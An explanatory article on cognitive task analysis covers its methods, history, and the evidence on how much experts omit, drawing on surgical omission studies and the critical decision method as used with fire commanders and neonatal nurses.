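# Cognitive task analysis: drawing out what experts know so that others can learn it

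## What cognitive task analysis is

Cognitive task analysis (CTA) is a set of methods for finding the knowledge, judgments and decisions that a person needs to do a task well, beyond the actions that anyone can watch. Analysts mostly use it on experts, often to teach what they find to beginners. Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) retells a well-known example from neonatal intensive care. Experienced nurses could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive, but at first they could not tell researchers how. The researchers then asked about specific incidents and identified a range of signs and patterns, some of which had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

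The nurses had tacit knowledge, which is knowledge a person uses in action but cannot fully put into words. They could say a good deal once someone asked about a particular baby, but the general question "How do you know?" left them stuck.

Much of the material from those interviews was a list of cues, the perceptible features of a situation that an expert uses to judge what is happening or what to do. Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, collected cues for a different illness, a bowel disease called necrotizing enterocolitis that kills 20 to 40 per cent of the infants who get it. The infant's girth increases, its colour changes, it becomes more or less active, or it just doesn't look right. Nearly all of these cues have an innocent explanation when they occur alone, and most infants on the ward will show some of them at some point, so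 experienced nurses watch for the combination.

The same disease provides an example of a decision point, a moment in a task when the performer must choose between courses of action. One or two early digestive signs make an experienced nurse suspicious, and the nurse keeps watching for more. If two or more appear together with signs of infection, the nurse will usually call a doctor or the charge nurse, so that someone can stop the feeds and examine the infant. The decision is whether to keep watching or call, and a trainee who has memorised every sign may still not know when to make it.

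Laura Militello, who has worked on these methods since joining Klein's research company in 1991, explains each word of the name in *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods* (2026). "Cognitive" covers things like deciding, solving problems and making sense of a situation, as opposed to the separate study of memory or attention in a laboratory. "Task" means real work, done by someone who has relevant experience and cares how it turns out. "Analysis" means a systematic review of what the interviews and observations produced. The analyst has to do more than write down the expert's explanation. Kahneman and Klein say that researchers cannot expect people to explain accurately why they decided as they did, and that the interviews only give a basis for inferring the reasons. A CTA therefore produces an inference about how someone thinks, which can be wrong.

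### How it differs from listing what people do

The older way to prepare training is behavioural task analysis, which breaks a job into its visible actions and puts them in order. This works for many jobs. For example, an ordered list of a mechanic's actions is most of what a beginner needs to change a wheel.

A behavioural analysis of a computer programmer's work might include the line "prepares flowcharts". An observer could confirm this, but it is almost useless to someone learning to program. The hard part is working out what the program has to do, which pieces to separate and what could go wrong, and most of that happens before the programmer starts drawing. Brown, Power and Gore (2024), in *Cognitive Task Analysis*, make the same point with a personnel director who has to reallocate resources when a company moves quickly to home working. An observer can see when the director makes a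 decision and what steps follow, but it is much harder to see which cues the director used, how much time pressure or staff worries affected the decision, and what past experience the director drew on.

A closer relative is the critical incident technique, which the psychologist John Flanagan published in 1954. Its users also ask people to reconstruct specific incidents, and the best-known CTA interview, the critical decision method (CDM), grew out of it. According to Brown and colleagues, researchers use Flanagan's technique to find out what someone did in an incident and for what purpose, while in a CTA they keep probing for the thinking behind the actions. Brown and colleagues also advise anyone who mainly wants to know the characteristics of a task to use another method, which seems right given how much work a CTA takes.

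### The steps of an analysis

Accounts of CTA usually give five steps.

1. Collect preliminary knowledge. The analyst reads manuals and textbooks, talks to people in the field and learns what the main tasks are. Militello says this can take several weeks.
2. Identify knowledge representations. The analyst works out what form the knowledge is likely to take: a procedure with branches, say, or a set of cues tied to judgments, or a network of related concepts. The choice shapes the questions, because someone who expects a procedure will ask "what do you do next?" and may never ask "what did you notice?"
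3. Elicit. Elicitation is getting knowledge out of an expert by questions, set tasks or observation.
4. Analyse and verify. The analyst sorts the material into categories, compares experts with one another and checks the result, often by having a second person code some of the same material independently or by taking the findings back to experts.
5. Format the results for use. They may become a training scenario, a checklist, the rules of a computer program or the layout of a screen.

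Other schemes divide the process differently. Brown and colleagues use three phases: elicitation, analysis and representation. The term "representation" can confuse readers because in this scheme it comes last and means presenting the findings so that other people can use them, whereas in the five-step scheme it comes second and means the form of the knowledge the analyst is looking for.

In the bowel disease example, a good part of the expertise was in how the signs were sorted, so the fifth step was more than clerical work. The nursing textbooks that Militello consulted already included the common signs but often did not separate early ones from late ones. The analysis sorted the signs into early digestive cues, cues of infection and late digestive cues, and listed what an experienced nurse would do about each group.

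The analyst first has to decide who counts as an expert, which is hard because most occupations have nothing like chess ratings. Researchers generally go by the opinion of colleagues instead. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters who say that a fire would not have spread as far if a different officer had been there. They think such judgments are good enough for most studies of this kind, provided there is a consensus and some evidence that it reflects real success. They also conclude that an intuition deserves trust only if the person works in a reasonably predictable environment and has had the chance to learn its regularities, and that confidence is not reliable evidence of being right. An analyst who interviews a respected figure in a field where nobody forecasts well may therefore carry out every step of CTA properly and still record that person's mistakes as expertise.

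### Four families of technique

The psychologist Nancy Cooke reviewed techniques for eliciting knowledge and sorted them into three families: observations and interviews, process tracing, and conceptual techniques (MIT OpenCourseWare, *Reading Summary*, 2005). Later classifications add formal models.

- Observation and interview: the analyst watches people work, or asks them about the work, as in the CDM.
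- Process tracing: the analyst records what a person says or does in the course of a particular task, for instance by asking the person to think aloud.
- Conceptual techniques: the analyst maps the concepts an expert uses and how they relate, for instance by having the expert sort cards into groups or rate how similar two terms are.
- Formal models: the analyst writes the task out as explicit goals and rules, precise enough to predict what a person will do or to run on a computer.

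The types of cognitive task analysis overlap. For example, PARI (precursor, action, result, interpretation) is the US Air Force's method for studying how technicians find faults. It is both a structured interview and a process trace, because the expert answers the questions while solving a problem that a second expert has set.

### Where it came from

The phrase "cognitive task analysis" came out of research on instruction in the 1970s, when psychologists such as Robert Glaser and Lauren Resnick were studying how to help novices think more like experts. Militello connects its appearance to a change in work. As machines took over physical and repetitive jobs, people were left with the parts that needed judgment, and a list of observable behaviour captured less and less of what a worker had to be able to do.

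The US Air Force faced an acute form of this problem in the 1980s. Aircraft systems were getting more complex, and technicians had only a short enlistment in which to master them. The Air Force had also decided that maintenance staff should specialise less and be competent in several related jobs. *A Procedural Guide to Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hall, Gott and Pokorny, 1995) describes research from 1985 to 1990 that drew on studies of more than 200 aircraft maintenance technicians, whose main job was troubleshooting.

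Drilling people in fixed procedures could not achieve that. A technician who has learned a procedure by rote can deal with the faults the course covered but struggles with others. Hall and colleagues argued that technicians also needed to know why a procedure works, since someone who knows the reasons can invent a new procedure or reconstruct a forgotten one. They divided a technician's knowledge into three parts: how to carry out procedures, how the equipment works, and how to decide what to do and when. A behavioural analysis captures the first reasonably well. The Air Force researchers set out to capture all three, with a method standardised enough for non-psychologists to use.

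A separate line of work began in the mid-1980s, when Klein and two colleagues studied how fire company commanders make good decisions with no time to compare alternatives. Kahneman and Klein recount that the commanders usually came up with only one option, not the two the researchers had expected them to weigh. A commander recognised the kind of situation it was, thought of a plausible action and imagined carrying it out, then used it, adjusted it or went on to the next most plausible. If decisions are made this way, there is little point in asking a commander to list the pros and cons of each option, because the commander never compared options. It is more useful to ask what the commander saw and what it brought to mind.

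This kind of research became a movement after the USS *Vincennes*, one of the most technologically advanced ships in the US Navy, shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake in 1988. The Navy responded with a research programme on decisions under stress, and in 1989 a group of 30 researchers met to compare what they knew about firefighters, nuclear plant controllers, military officers and others who decide under pressure. They called their approach naturalistic decision making. It meant studying skilled people at real work, where goals are often vague and the stakes high, rather than giving university students carefully defined problems, as experiments usually did. CTA became one of its main tools.

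### More than a hundred names

In the early 1990s, staff at Klein's company interviewed fighter pilots about dogfights, musicians about one-to-one teaching, and women who ran households about getting stains out of laundry. Militello recalls that they weren't sure whether this work was cognitive task analysis or, if it was, whether the critical decision method was a complete analysis by itself or only part of one.

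Yates and Feldon (2011), in *Advancing the practice of cognitive task analysis*, found over 100 different CTA methods in the literature. There are so many partly because several research communities developed similar methods more or less independently. Analysts also adapt the method to each new project, as they should, and some of the adaptations get their own names. In 1998, Militello and a colleague published a set of three shorter interviews called applied cognitive task analysis (ACTA). Other researchers later merged one of the three, the Knowledge Audit, with the CDM and called the result the Critical Decision Audit. A group at Mitre, an American research organisation, produced another version for people who work alongside automated systems.

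Definitions differ even on what counts as a CTA, so two people who both say they have done one can have done almost nothing in common. Kahneman and Klein define CTA methods as semi-structured interview techniques, but the four-family scheme can include a formal model that an analyst could build without interviewing anyone.

In 2011, Yates and Feldon examined whether the names of CTA methods correspond to anything consistent. They started from 1,065 studies, counted how often each method appeared, and coded a sample of the most frequently published ones by their elicitation and analysis techniques. They found an inconsistent match between the methods and what people used them for. Existing classifications mostly sorted methods by procedure and included little about what each was good for or why it worked, so analysts could misapply the methods and had trouble comparing them. Yates and Feldon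 concluded that CTA was "currently more craft than technology", with no robust basis for choosing one method over another. A craft can still produce good work, but the label on a study is weak evidence of what happened in it. A reader learns more from who the experts were, how the researchers chose them, whether they described a remembered event or worked through a live problem, what questions they answered, and how the analyst derived the findings from what they said. Any average of "the effect of CTA" also combines some quite different procedures.

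Whatever name it goes by, CTA rests on two testable claims. The first is that its methods recover knowledge that experts would leave out if simply asked to explain their job. The second is that people who learn from the results become better at the work. The first could be true without the second, because experts may rely on a real cue that nobody manages to teach.

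## Why experts leave out much of what they know

Analysts have to do more than record and transcribe what experts say, because experts leave out much of what they know. In studies, surgeons, physicists and teachers have all fallen well short of describing their work fully, often while trying hard to be thorough. The usual explanation is that practice changes the form of a skill. Experts no longer notice themselves doing much of what a beginner does deliberately, so they can't describe it.

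### How steps disappear with practice

The best-known version of this explanation comes from the psychologist John Anderson, who argued in *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill* (1981) that a beginner starts with facts from an instructor or textbook. To use them, the beginner has to keep them in working memory, the small store of what a person is thinking about at a given moment, and work out what they imply at each step. This is slow, and beginners often talk themselves through it. With practice, the facts turn into rules of the form "if this is the goal and that is the situation, do this", and the rules run without the person consulting the facts.

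Someone dialling an unfamiliar telephone number, to take a simple case, follows one rule for the first digit and another for each later digit, and has to remember the number throughout. Practice changes these rules in two ways. Composition joins rules that regularly follow one another, so that a single rule dials two digits. Proceduralization builds specific facts, here the digits, into the rule, so that the person no longer has to recall them. The rule might become "if the goal is to dial Mary's number, dial 4 and then 3." Eventually one rule dials all seven digits. Anderson remarks that he knows some numbers only as a way of dialling, not as facts.

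He also recorded a student learning to use the geometry rule that two triangles are congruent if two sides and the angle between them match. The first time, the student read the rule out, paused repeatedly, hunted for each side in turn, lost track of the angle and went back to check the wording. Four problems later, the student looked at a new diagram and guessed, "right off the top of my head", that this was the rule to use. If an interviewer had then asked how the student knew, the student could have recalled thinking about the angle on the first problem, but may have had no such thought to recall from the last one.

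Anderson's rules are theoretical, and nobody has observed two of them merging. Gordon Logan's instance theory (1988) explains the same speed-up differently. In this theory, people store the solution each time they solve a problem, and eventually recalling an old answer becomes faster than working out a new one. A child may count for ten seconds to add 6 and 7, while an adult recalls the answer. The difference between the theories matters little to an interviewer, because in both the expert no longer goes through the intermediate steps.

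People also pay less attention to a task as they practice it, and this change sometimes happens quickly. Reber and Kotovsky (1997), in *Implicit Learning in Problem Solving*, gave people a puzzle called Balls and Boxes along with a second task that took up part of their working memory. The more working memory the second task took up, the longer people needed to solve the puzzle. When they solved the puzzle again, they did much better and the second task no longer slowed them down, although the puzzle was still challenging. Years of practice take this much further, to what psychologists call automaticity, where experts use a skill with little attention and can report little about how they do it.

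Stephen Blessing and Anderson studied skipped steps directly in 1996, using an artificial kind of algebra in which people rearranged strings of symbols. They distinguished two kinds of skipping, which Blessing and Dronek explain in *The Effect of Einstellung on Compositional Processes* (2006). A solver may stop writing a step down but still perform it mentally, and with more practice may stop performing it at all. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997) point out that people who talk while they work also stop mentioning the worked examples they relied on at first.

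An interviewer can still ask about a step that someone performs mentally, and people may keep performing a step in their heads after they stop writing it down. Blessing and Dronek had 26 students solve 96 of the symbol problems. Half had to leave out the middle line from the start, and the other half only after 48 problems. At intervals the students also judged whether one line followed from another, sometimes with the middle line missing. For those who began skipping late, the extra time needed to judge pairs with a missing line grew over the experiment, which suggested that they had never stopped doing the step in their heads. People who are already quick at the separate steps may have little reason to merge them. The experiment was small, but it suggests that an expert who doesn't mention a step may still be doing it.

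Anderson's mechanism also builds new rules without deleting the old facts, so a surgeon who no longer thinks about the reason for a step may still remember it when asked. Other knowledge was never put into words. Some of the signs of infection that the neonatal nurses used were not in the nursing or medical literature, so the nurses had no earlier lesson to recall and had to work out what they had been seeing.

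### Whether people can report their own reasons

People's answers to questions about their own thinking may also be wrong. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued, in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. In one of their studies, shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but none mentioned its position. When the researchers suggested that position had mattered, nearly all the shoppers denied it.

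Nisbett and Wilson also compared people's explanations of their own behaviour with the guesses of outsiders who had only read a description of the situation. The explanations and guesses were often similar, so the researchers concluded that people mostly explain themselves using common theories about why anyone would act that way. If the theory is right, the explanation is too, but the person didn't reach it by looking inward.

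K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people can report what they attended to while it is still in working memory, or shortly afterwards, and that these reports are usable evidence even though they are incomplete. But people infer an answer instead of remembering one, they argued, when they are asked about something they never attended to, when they are asked for a reason, or when they are asked so late that the memory has faded. On this view, the stockings study shows only that shoppers couldn't report something they had never had in mind.

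Later experiments support Ericsson and Simon on method. In 2011 Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best combined 94 studies that compared people who talked while working with people who worked silently. Only voicing their thoughts did not detectably affect how well people performed. Having to describe or explain what they were doing changed their performance, generally for the better, so asking people for explanations alters the thinking that researchers are trying to record.

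The two sides disagree less about expert skill than the dispute suggests. Ericsson and Simon also held that intermediate steps drop out of a person's reports as a skill becomes automatic. Their work suggests asking "What were you looking at?", which may prompt a memory, rather than "Why did you do that?", which encourages the expert to theorize. (The same doubt applies to an AI system's account of its own reasoning.) But their conditions for trusting a report are strict, and an interview about an incident from last year doesn't meet them, however good the questions are.

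Even physicists, whose work includes explaining things, can give explanations that don't match their own predictions. In 1994 Nancy Cooke, whose classification of CTA techniques is still in use, and Sarah Breedin published an experiment in which physics experts predicted the paths of moving objects and wrote down how they had reached their predictions. The paths the researchers derived from these explanations differed significantly from the ones the experts had predicted. The paper's title, *Constructing Naive Theories of Motion on the Fly*, suggests that this may happen because people put a theory together when someone asks for it. This is worse for teaching than an omission, which someone may notice and ask about. These explanations looked complete, but a student who followed one would have got a different answer from the physicist who wrote it.

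### What surgeons leave out when they teach

Much of the research that counts what experts leave out comes from surgery, particularly from the University of Southern California. Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, filmed three surgeons teaching a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera, to junior doctors who were only watching. All three were known in their department as outstanding teachers. The researchers told them to think out loud and to be as thorough as possible about steps and decisions. Afterwards each surgeon described the procedure again from memory and then answered an analyst's detailed questions about the film.

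The researchers used those last interviews to draw up a list of 26 essential steps and a separate list of decision points, such as judging how hard one can push without causing harm. They then went back to the films and counted how many items on each list the surgeons had covered while teaching.

| | Named the step | Explained how to do it | Stated the decision point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
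| Surgeon B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| Surgeon C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

The drop from the first column to the second is the most useful result for a teacher. Surgeon C named half the steps but explained how to do only about a quarter of them. A trainee who is told that it is time to get past the splenic flexure, a sharp bend in the colon, still doesn't know how to do it.

The decision figures are rough. Sullivan and colleagues give the length of the decision list as 16 in some places and 14 in others. Surgeon B's 25 per cent would be four items out of 16, and no whole number of items out of 14 produces it, so 16 is probably right. With either length, mentioning one more decision raises a surgeon's score by six or seven percentage points. Only one analyst did the work, so nobody knows whether a second would have drawn up the same lists.

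*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) covers a different operation, cricothyrotomy, in which a surgeon opens an emergency airway through the front of the neck. Researchers filmed three experts teaching it, then interviewed them and three other surgeons and compiled a master list of 46 items: 14 pieces of clinical knowledge, 27 actions and 5 decisions. While teaching, the filmed experts left out on average 71 per cent of the clinical knowledge, 51 per cent of the actions and 73 per cent of the decisions. They explained how to perform an action only 13 per cent of the time.

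Those averages work out at about 18 of the 46 items. When the interviewer simply asked the surgeons to describe the operation, they gave about 20. With the prompting techniques of CTA, the average rose to 31. The small difference between 18 and 20 counts against the idea that surgeons leave things out mainly because they are busy teaching, since they left out nearly as much when they had nothing else to do.

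### Where the 70 per cent figure comes from

Writers on CTA often repeat that experts omit about 70 per cent of what they know. The figure traces back to Richard Clark, an educational psychologist at the University of Southern California and a co-author of the colonoscopy study. In a set of conference slides, *Recent Neuroscience and Cognitive Research Findings on Cyber Learning*, Clark (2010) wrote that top experts provide only 30 per cent of the information about how they perform tasks. He cited no study for the figure there.

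The wording of the 70 per cent figure varies between sources. In a course description, *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills*, Yates, Feldon and Clark apply it to the decisions experts make. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* also gives it as a share of decisions, but for medical experts teaching novices. In a dissertation on how good English teachers teach essay writing, *Using Individual Cognitive Task Analysis to Capture Expert Writing Instruction*, Jury (2015) writes that experts omit "up to 70%" of critical information, which makes a typical figure a maximum and extends it from decisions to information in general.

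The published counts support the 70 per cent figure best for decisions. In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, Clark's group asked trauma surgeons to describe an emergency shunt, a tube that carries blood past a damaged artery. Four of them described it from memory and left out nearly 70 per cent of the necessary decision steps. The three colonoscopy surgeons left out about 65 per cent on average, and the cricothyrotomy surgeons 73 per cent. So 70 per cent fairly summarises the share of decision steps that about ten surgeons left out across three procedures.

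The figure is too high for actions alone. The colonoscopy surgeons failed to name a little under half of the steps. The cricothyrotomy surgeons omitted about half of the actions and about 60 per cent of all 46 items. Nobody has established a rate for experts in general, and there is no obvious reason why an accountant or a pilot should have the same rate as a surgeon.

### How far to trust the counts

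Measuring how much experts omit requires a complete list of steps, and in all of these studies that list came from CTA itself. Sullivan and colleagues acknowledge that they could find no established standard for colonoscopy. In the shunt study, the list came from a CTA interview with only one surgeon, and a vascular surgeon then approved the list. If CTA adds steps that don't matter, experts who sensibly leave them out will seem to have forgotten them.

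A list that combines several experts' steps can also exaggerate how much each expert leaves out. If three surgeons each use 20 steps, of which 10 are common to all three and 10 are used by that surgeon alone, the merged list has 40 steps. Each surgeon then appears to have omitted half of the operation, even if all three recalled every step they use. Jury merged interviews with three teachers and had a fourth check the result. Under that method, a teacher who gets good results without a particular technique still counts as having omitted it.

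Careful researchers can reduce this. For *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011) interviewed six trauma surgeons separately about cricothyrotomy and had each correct the write-up of their own interview. They then merged the six write-ups and sent the result to all the surgeons to revise, which gave them a chance to remove a colleague's personal habits. Researchers must still decide how finely to divide the operation. Campbell and colleagues scored trainees on a checklist of 17 steps, whereas the 2014 study counted 46 items for the same operation, and a surgeon's omission rate could differ a good deal between the two.

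The surgeons may have had no reason to mention some of the missing items. The colonoscopy lists include removing polyps and choosing between two kinds of snare to remove them. Each surgeon was filmed only once, and one whose patient had no polyps might well say nothing about snares. The lists also start with obtaining consent and checking that the equipment works, which a surgeon might assume a young doctor already knows about.

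A good teacher also leaves things out on purpose, because a beginner can take in only so much. Sullivan and colleagues tried to rule this out by telling the surgeons to be thorough and by asking them to describe the procedure again after the film. But the percentages are based only on the teaching, so the second description doesn't rule out deliberate omissions there. The cricothyrotomy interviews are better evidence, because those surgeons were talking to an analyst rather than a beginner and still volunteered fewer than half of the items.

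The rise from 20 to 31 is the strongest result in this group of studies because it compares what experts describe unprompted with what they can describe when prompted. But the prompting came after the free description, and people often remember more on a second attempt, whatever the method. A fairer test would also have had another group of surgeons try again without the special questions, which none of these studies did.

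The extra 11 items also count against the strongest version of the automaticity theory. Sullivan and colleagues write that experts have "literally lost access" to the steps and decisions they omit. If that were true of everything experts omit, no interview could recover any of it. It is more likely that practice stops the steps from coming to mind unprompted, and that a specific enough question lets the expert remember or reconstruct them.

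Nisbett and Wilson's objection applies again when experts reconstruct their decisions. A surgeon who can't remember weighing a decision may report the one that a sensible surgeon would have weighed. Colleagues who check the list will probably agree with it, since they learned the same theory of the operation. Their agreement is good evidence that the step is reasonable, but much weaker evidence that any of them actually takes it.

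The average surgeon still failed to mention 15 of the 46 items, about a third, even after an interview designed to draw them out. Some of those are probably steps that only other surgeons use. Others may be so automatic that the surgeon can't describe them even when prompted, and an analyst who wants them will have to watch the surgeon operate.

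## Interviewing experts about difficult past incidents

Specific questions may help experts recall things that general questions don't, so an interviewer needs something specific to ask about. The critical decision method (CDM) uses one difficult incident from the expert's own past. The interviewer goes through it several times, asking set questions about cues and choices. According to Gary Klein's *Critical Decision Method*, a short history on his website, Klein developed the method with Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco during a project on fire commanders for the US Army Research Institute.

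The interviewer looks for a difficult incident, one that was out of the ordinary but that the expert handled well because of experience. Klein and MacGregor (1988) explain why in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*. Routine work is hard to ask about because the expert does it automatically. A completely new problem is no better, since the expert is a novice at it too and can only show general reasoning ability.

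### The recognition-primed decision model

The questions come from the recognition-primed decision model, a theory of how experienced people decide under time pressure. In this model, a fire commander's decision starts when the commander recognises the situation as typical of a kind met before. This recognition gives the commander a sense of what is achievable, which cues to watch, what should happen next and what people usually do about it. Fire commanders rarely did anything like decision analysis, the textbook procedure of listing every possible action and its outcomes, multiplying each outcome's value by its probability, adding up the results for each action, and choosing the action with the highest total.

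How much a commander thinks before acting depends on the time available and on how well the usual response fits. Sometimes the commander acts without deliberating, as when one sees that a simple fire in a laundry chute has spread through the top floor of an apartment building and calls a second alarm. If there is a little time, the commander may imagine the action before ordering it. The leader of one rescue team knew what he wanted to do but still ran through it in his mind once or twice.

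In the most elaborate case, the usual response won't work. A commander trying to rescue an unconscious woman from an overpass thought of the standard harness and realised it would fail. He considered and rejected another standard piece of equipment. Then he thought of a ladder belt, imagined using it, and went ahead. He considered the three options one at a time and never compared them, because he only needed one that was good enough.

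Basing an interview on this model carries some risk of circularity, since interviewers who expect recognition may ask questions that lead experts to describe it. The firefighters' interview guide included questions, for every key decision, about what other options the officer had considered and how he had chosen, so the officers had a chance to contradict the model. But they could not have reported a comparison that happened too fast for them to notice.

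### One incident, several passes

Klein and MacGregor say they have varied the interview between settings, but the version for city fire officers, which took about two hours, is a good guide to the rest.

The interviewer first asks the officer to choose a recent incident, usually from the past three months, that was challenging to command and that a less experienced officer might have handled badly. Incidents involving mistakes are welcome because they can be especially informative. One fire chief chose his first tanker fire, from 18 months earlier. An overturned tanker full of jet fuel was burning on a motorway ramp in the morning rush hour, with a second tanker about fifty feet away.

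The officer then tells the whole story from the moment the alarm came in, and the interviewer interrupts as little as possible. This lets the officer decide what mattered before any question suggests an answer. Klein and MacGregor also found that people were more cooperative when the interviewer listened instead of interrogating them.

Next the two of them build a timeline of what happened, how long each part took and what information the officer had at each point. Often the officer draws a map as well. If clock times are hard to remember, the order of events will do, and the fire department's incident report may have times to check against. Putting events in order exposes gaps and contradictions. Going over them from a second angle also tends to bring back more detail, as it has in interviews with eyewitnesses. In the chief's timeline, he reached the fire within two minutes of the call,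 after following a column of black smoke because the dispatcher had given the wrong address. About 30 seconds later he had sized up the fire, started helping to move the injured driver and found out from him what was in the tank.

Once the timeline is agreed, the interviewer goes back over it and stops at each decision point. These include moments when the officer saw only one option but someone else might have chosen differently. The questions below are typical, though the wording changes with the job.

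| Question | Why it works |
|---|---|
| What could you see, hear or smell at that point? | It asks for something the expert attended to, which is easier to remember than a reason. |
| What were you trying to achieve? | When the goal changes partway through, the expert has usually just understood the situation differently. |
| What did you expect to happen next? | Experts seldom mention an expectation that came true, but it shows what kind of situation they thought they were in. |
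| What else could you have done, and why didn't you? | The answer shows whether the expert weighed alternatives, and often names a condition that rules one out. |
| Did it remind you of an earlier case? | The old case may contain the danger to look for. One commander moved a crowd back because he remembered a burning billboard crashing into the street. |
| What would have happened if you had done nothing? | It brings out the prediction that made the action seem necessary. |

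The chief said that he "immediately breathed a sigh of relief" when he saw that the tanker had ruptured along its length, because an explosion was less likely than if it had split in half. A trainee would probably have seen only an enormous fire. The chief's remark includes both a cue and its meaning, which someone summarising "how to fight a tanker fire" could easily leave out.

Later, when the chief thought things were under control, a storm sewer exploded behind him. He realised that burning fuel had got into the sewers and that he could no longer manage everything himself, so he called another alarm and put the next chief who arrived in charge of the sewers. Analysts mark points like this, where the person's understanding changed, and note whether the new information refined the old goal or replaced it.

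On the last pass, the interviewer asks what a novice would have missed. Interviewers using the fire officers' guide also ask at what point in their careers the officers would not have known enough to decide well. Experts who find it hard to describe their own skill have usually watched many juniors make mistakes, so they can describe it by contrasting it with those mistakes. Course designers can also use the answers as a list of likely mistakes.

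Afterwards the analyst checks the notes and timeline against the tape and writes up the incident from the expert's point of view. The analyst then works out what each decision depended on, a step Klein and MacGregor describe as largely inferential. The product may be a list of critical cues, a record of how the person's understanding changed, or just the stories, which administrators often prefer to tables. One sponsor was considering an expert system, a program meant to reproduce specialists' judgments, for work done by data analysts. The sponsor dropped the idea after reading short case studies of what the analysts did.

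### The neonatal intensive care studies

In a study published in 1993, Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter used the critical decision method (CDM) to interview 17 experienced nurses who could recognise an infection before a blood test detected it. The nurses first described incidents without any prompting, and they tended to leave cues out or mention them only vaguely. When the interviewers went back over the same incidents with probing questions, the nurses named many more cues. Of the 70 cues in the final list, 25 appeared nowhere in the medical or nursing literature.

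Militello used the method two years later for necrotizing enterocolitis, and her study is easier to follow from interview to result. She recruited 14 nurses whose managers had nominated them as experts in assessing patients. They had worked in neonatal intensive care for an average of ten years. She also recruited five nurses with about two years there. The nurses came from three hospitals, and each interview lasted one and a half to two hours.

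Each nurse described a time when she suspected the disease and was right. The interviewer built a timeline of the incident and used it to ask what she had thought and suspected at each stage. The interviewer then asked for two more incidents, one in which she had suspected the disease and been wrong, and one in which she had missed the early signs or attributed them to something else. The extra incidents matter because any sign would look like a good predictor if the interviewer collected only correct suspicions.

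Militello divided the accounts wherever the nurse's assessment of the baby had changed. This gave 117 segments, an average of 3.8 per incident, which implies about 31 incidents. For each segment, the coders recorded the cues, how concerned the nurse was on a four-level scale, whether she suspected the disease, and what she did. Militello then counted how often each cue came up at each level of concern.

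| Cue | Level 1 (28 segments) | Level 2 (20) | Level 3 (43) | Level 4 (26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in girth | 29% | 45% | 44% | 19% |
| Fluid drawn back from the stomach | 25% | 50% | 28% | 23% |
| Hidden blood in the stool | 11% | 40% | 19% | 12% |
| More pauses in breathing or slowing of the heart | not among the common cues | 35% | 58% | 42% |

The digestive signs were most common at level 2. Pauses in breathing and slowing of the heart peaked at level 3, where nurses mentioned them in more than half of the segments. So a sign from outside the abdomen often accompanied the move from mild suspicion to real worry. The nursing textbooks of the time concentrated on the abdomen and paid little attention to the rest of the infant.

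These are percentages of segments, not babies, and several segments may come from the same baby. A lower figure at level 4 doesn't mean the swelling had gone down, because a nurse who is already alarmed may have stopped mentioning it.

The interviews also showed how nurses responded to a cue. When one reading looked wrong, an experienced nurse checked that baby's chart for a harmless explanation, while watching for the signs she would expect next if the disease was developing. If the baby had a hard or discoloured abdomen, no bowel sounds or visible blood in the stool, she called the doctor at once.

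Crandall and Getchell-Reiter found cues that were missing from the literature, whereas the textbooks Militello examined mostly gave the signs but not their order.

In a later review, *The Critical Decision Method in Uncovering the Cognitive Work of Nursing*, Gazarian (2012) examined eight studies that used CDM and similarly concluded that nurses look for patterns of subtle cues over time and keep comparing the patient's present state with an earlier one. This support is only partly independent, since the review included neonatal studies. CDM is still used for similar problems. *Using the Delphi Technique and Critical Decisions Method* (2026) used interviews about recognising sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, to build simulation scenarios for nursing students. Militello has also used CDM for sepsis training at a children's hospital.

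### How much more it recovers

Crandall and Getchell-Reiter's comparison is good evidence that the probes draw out additional information, because the same nurses described the same incidents with and without them. But it has the same weakness as the surgical interviews, because the probes always came second.

The finding about the literature doesn't depend on that comparison, because a student could not have read about the 25 cues, whatever brought them out. An interview can't show whether all 25 are real signs of illness.

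Advocates of CTA also give a wider range, saying it produces 12 to 43 per cent more information than other methods. The percentage depends on whether the researchers counted cues, steps or decisions, and on how good the rival method was. The cricothyrotomy surgeons' gain from prompting works out at about 55 per cent, which is outside the range. A small gain can also be more useful than a large one if it includes the cue that separates a sick baby from a healthy one. The range suggests that careful interviewing usually draws out more information, but it would be unwise to plan a project around a figure from it.

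### Whether the results are reliable

One check is whether two people find the same things in the same transcript. In the enterocolitis study, two coders independently coded 24 of the 117 segments. Militello reports their agreement as kappa, a statistic that is 0 when coders agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.81 for the cues and 0.82 for the level of concern, which is very good, and 0.74 for whether the nurse suspected the disease. It was only 0.50 for the nurse's actions, which is odd because actions should be the easiest thing to identify. One coder then coded the remaining segments alone.

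These figures measure agreement only on coding, the last stage of the work. Both coders received accounts that someone had already elicited and divided into segments. Two interviewers might have drawn different accounts from the same nurse, or divided them differently, and a high kappa would not rule this out.

Another check is to ask the experts to review the results. Klein and MacGregor say that nearly everyone who read the finished report was pleased with its accuracy, and that some showed it to colleagues to explain how they thought. The grant description for the 1993 nurse study on Grantome included a plan to have highly experienced and novice nurses evaluate the validity and usefulness of the results. Good ratings would rule out gross misunderstanding by the interviewer but, as with the surgeons, would not rule out a mistaken belief that colleagues share.

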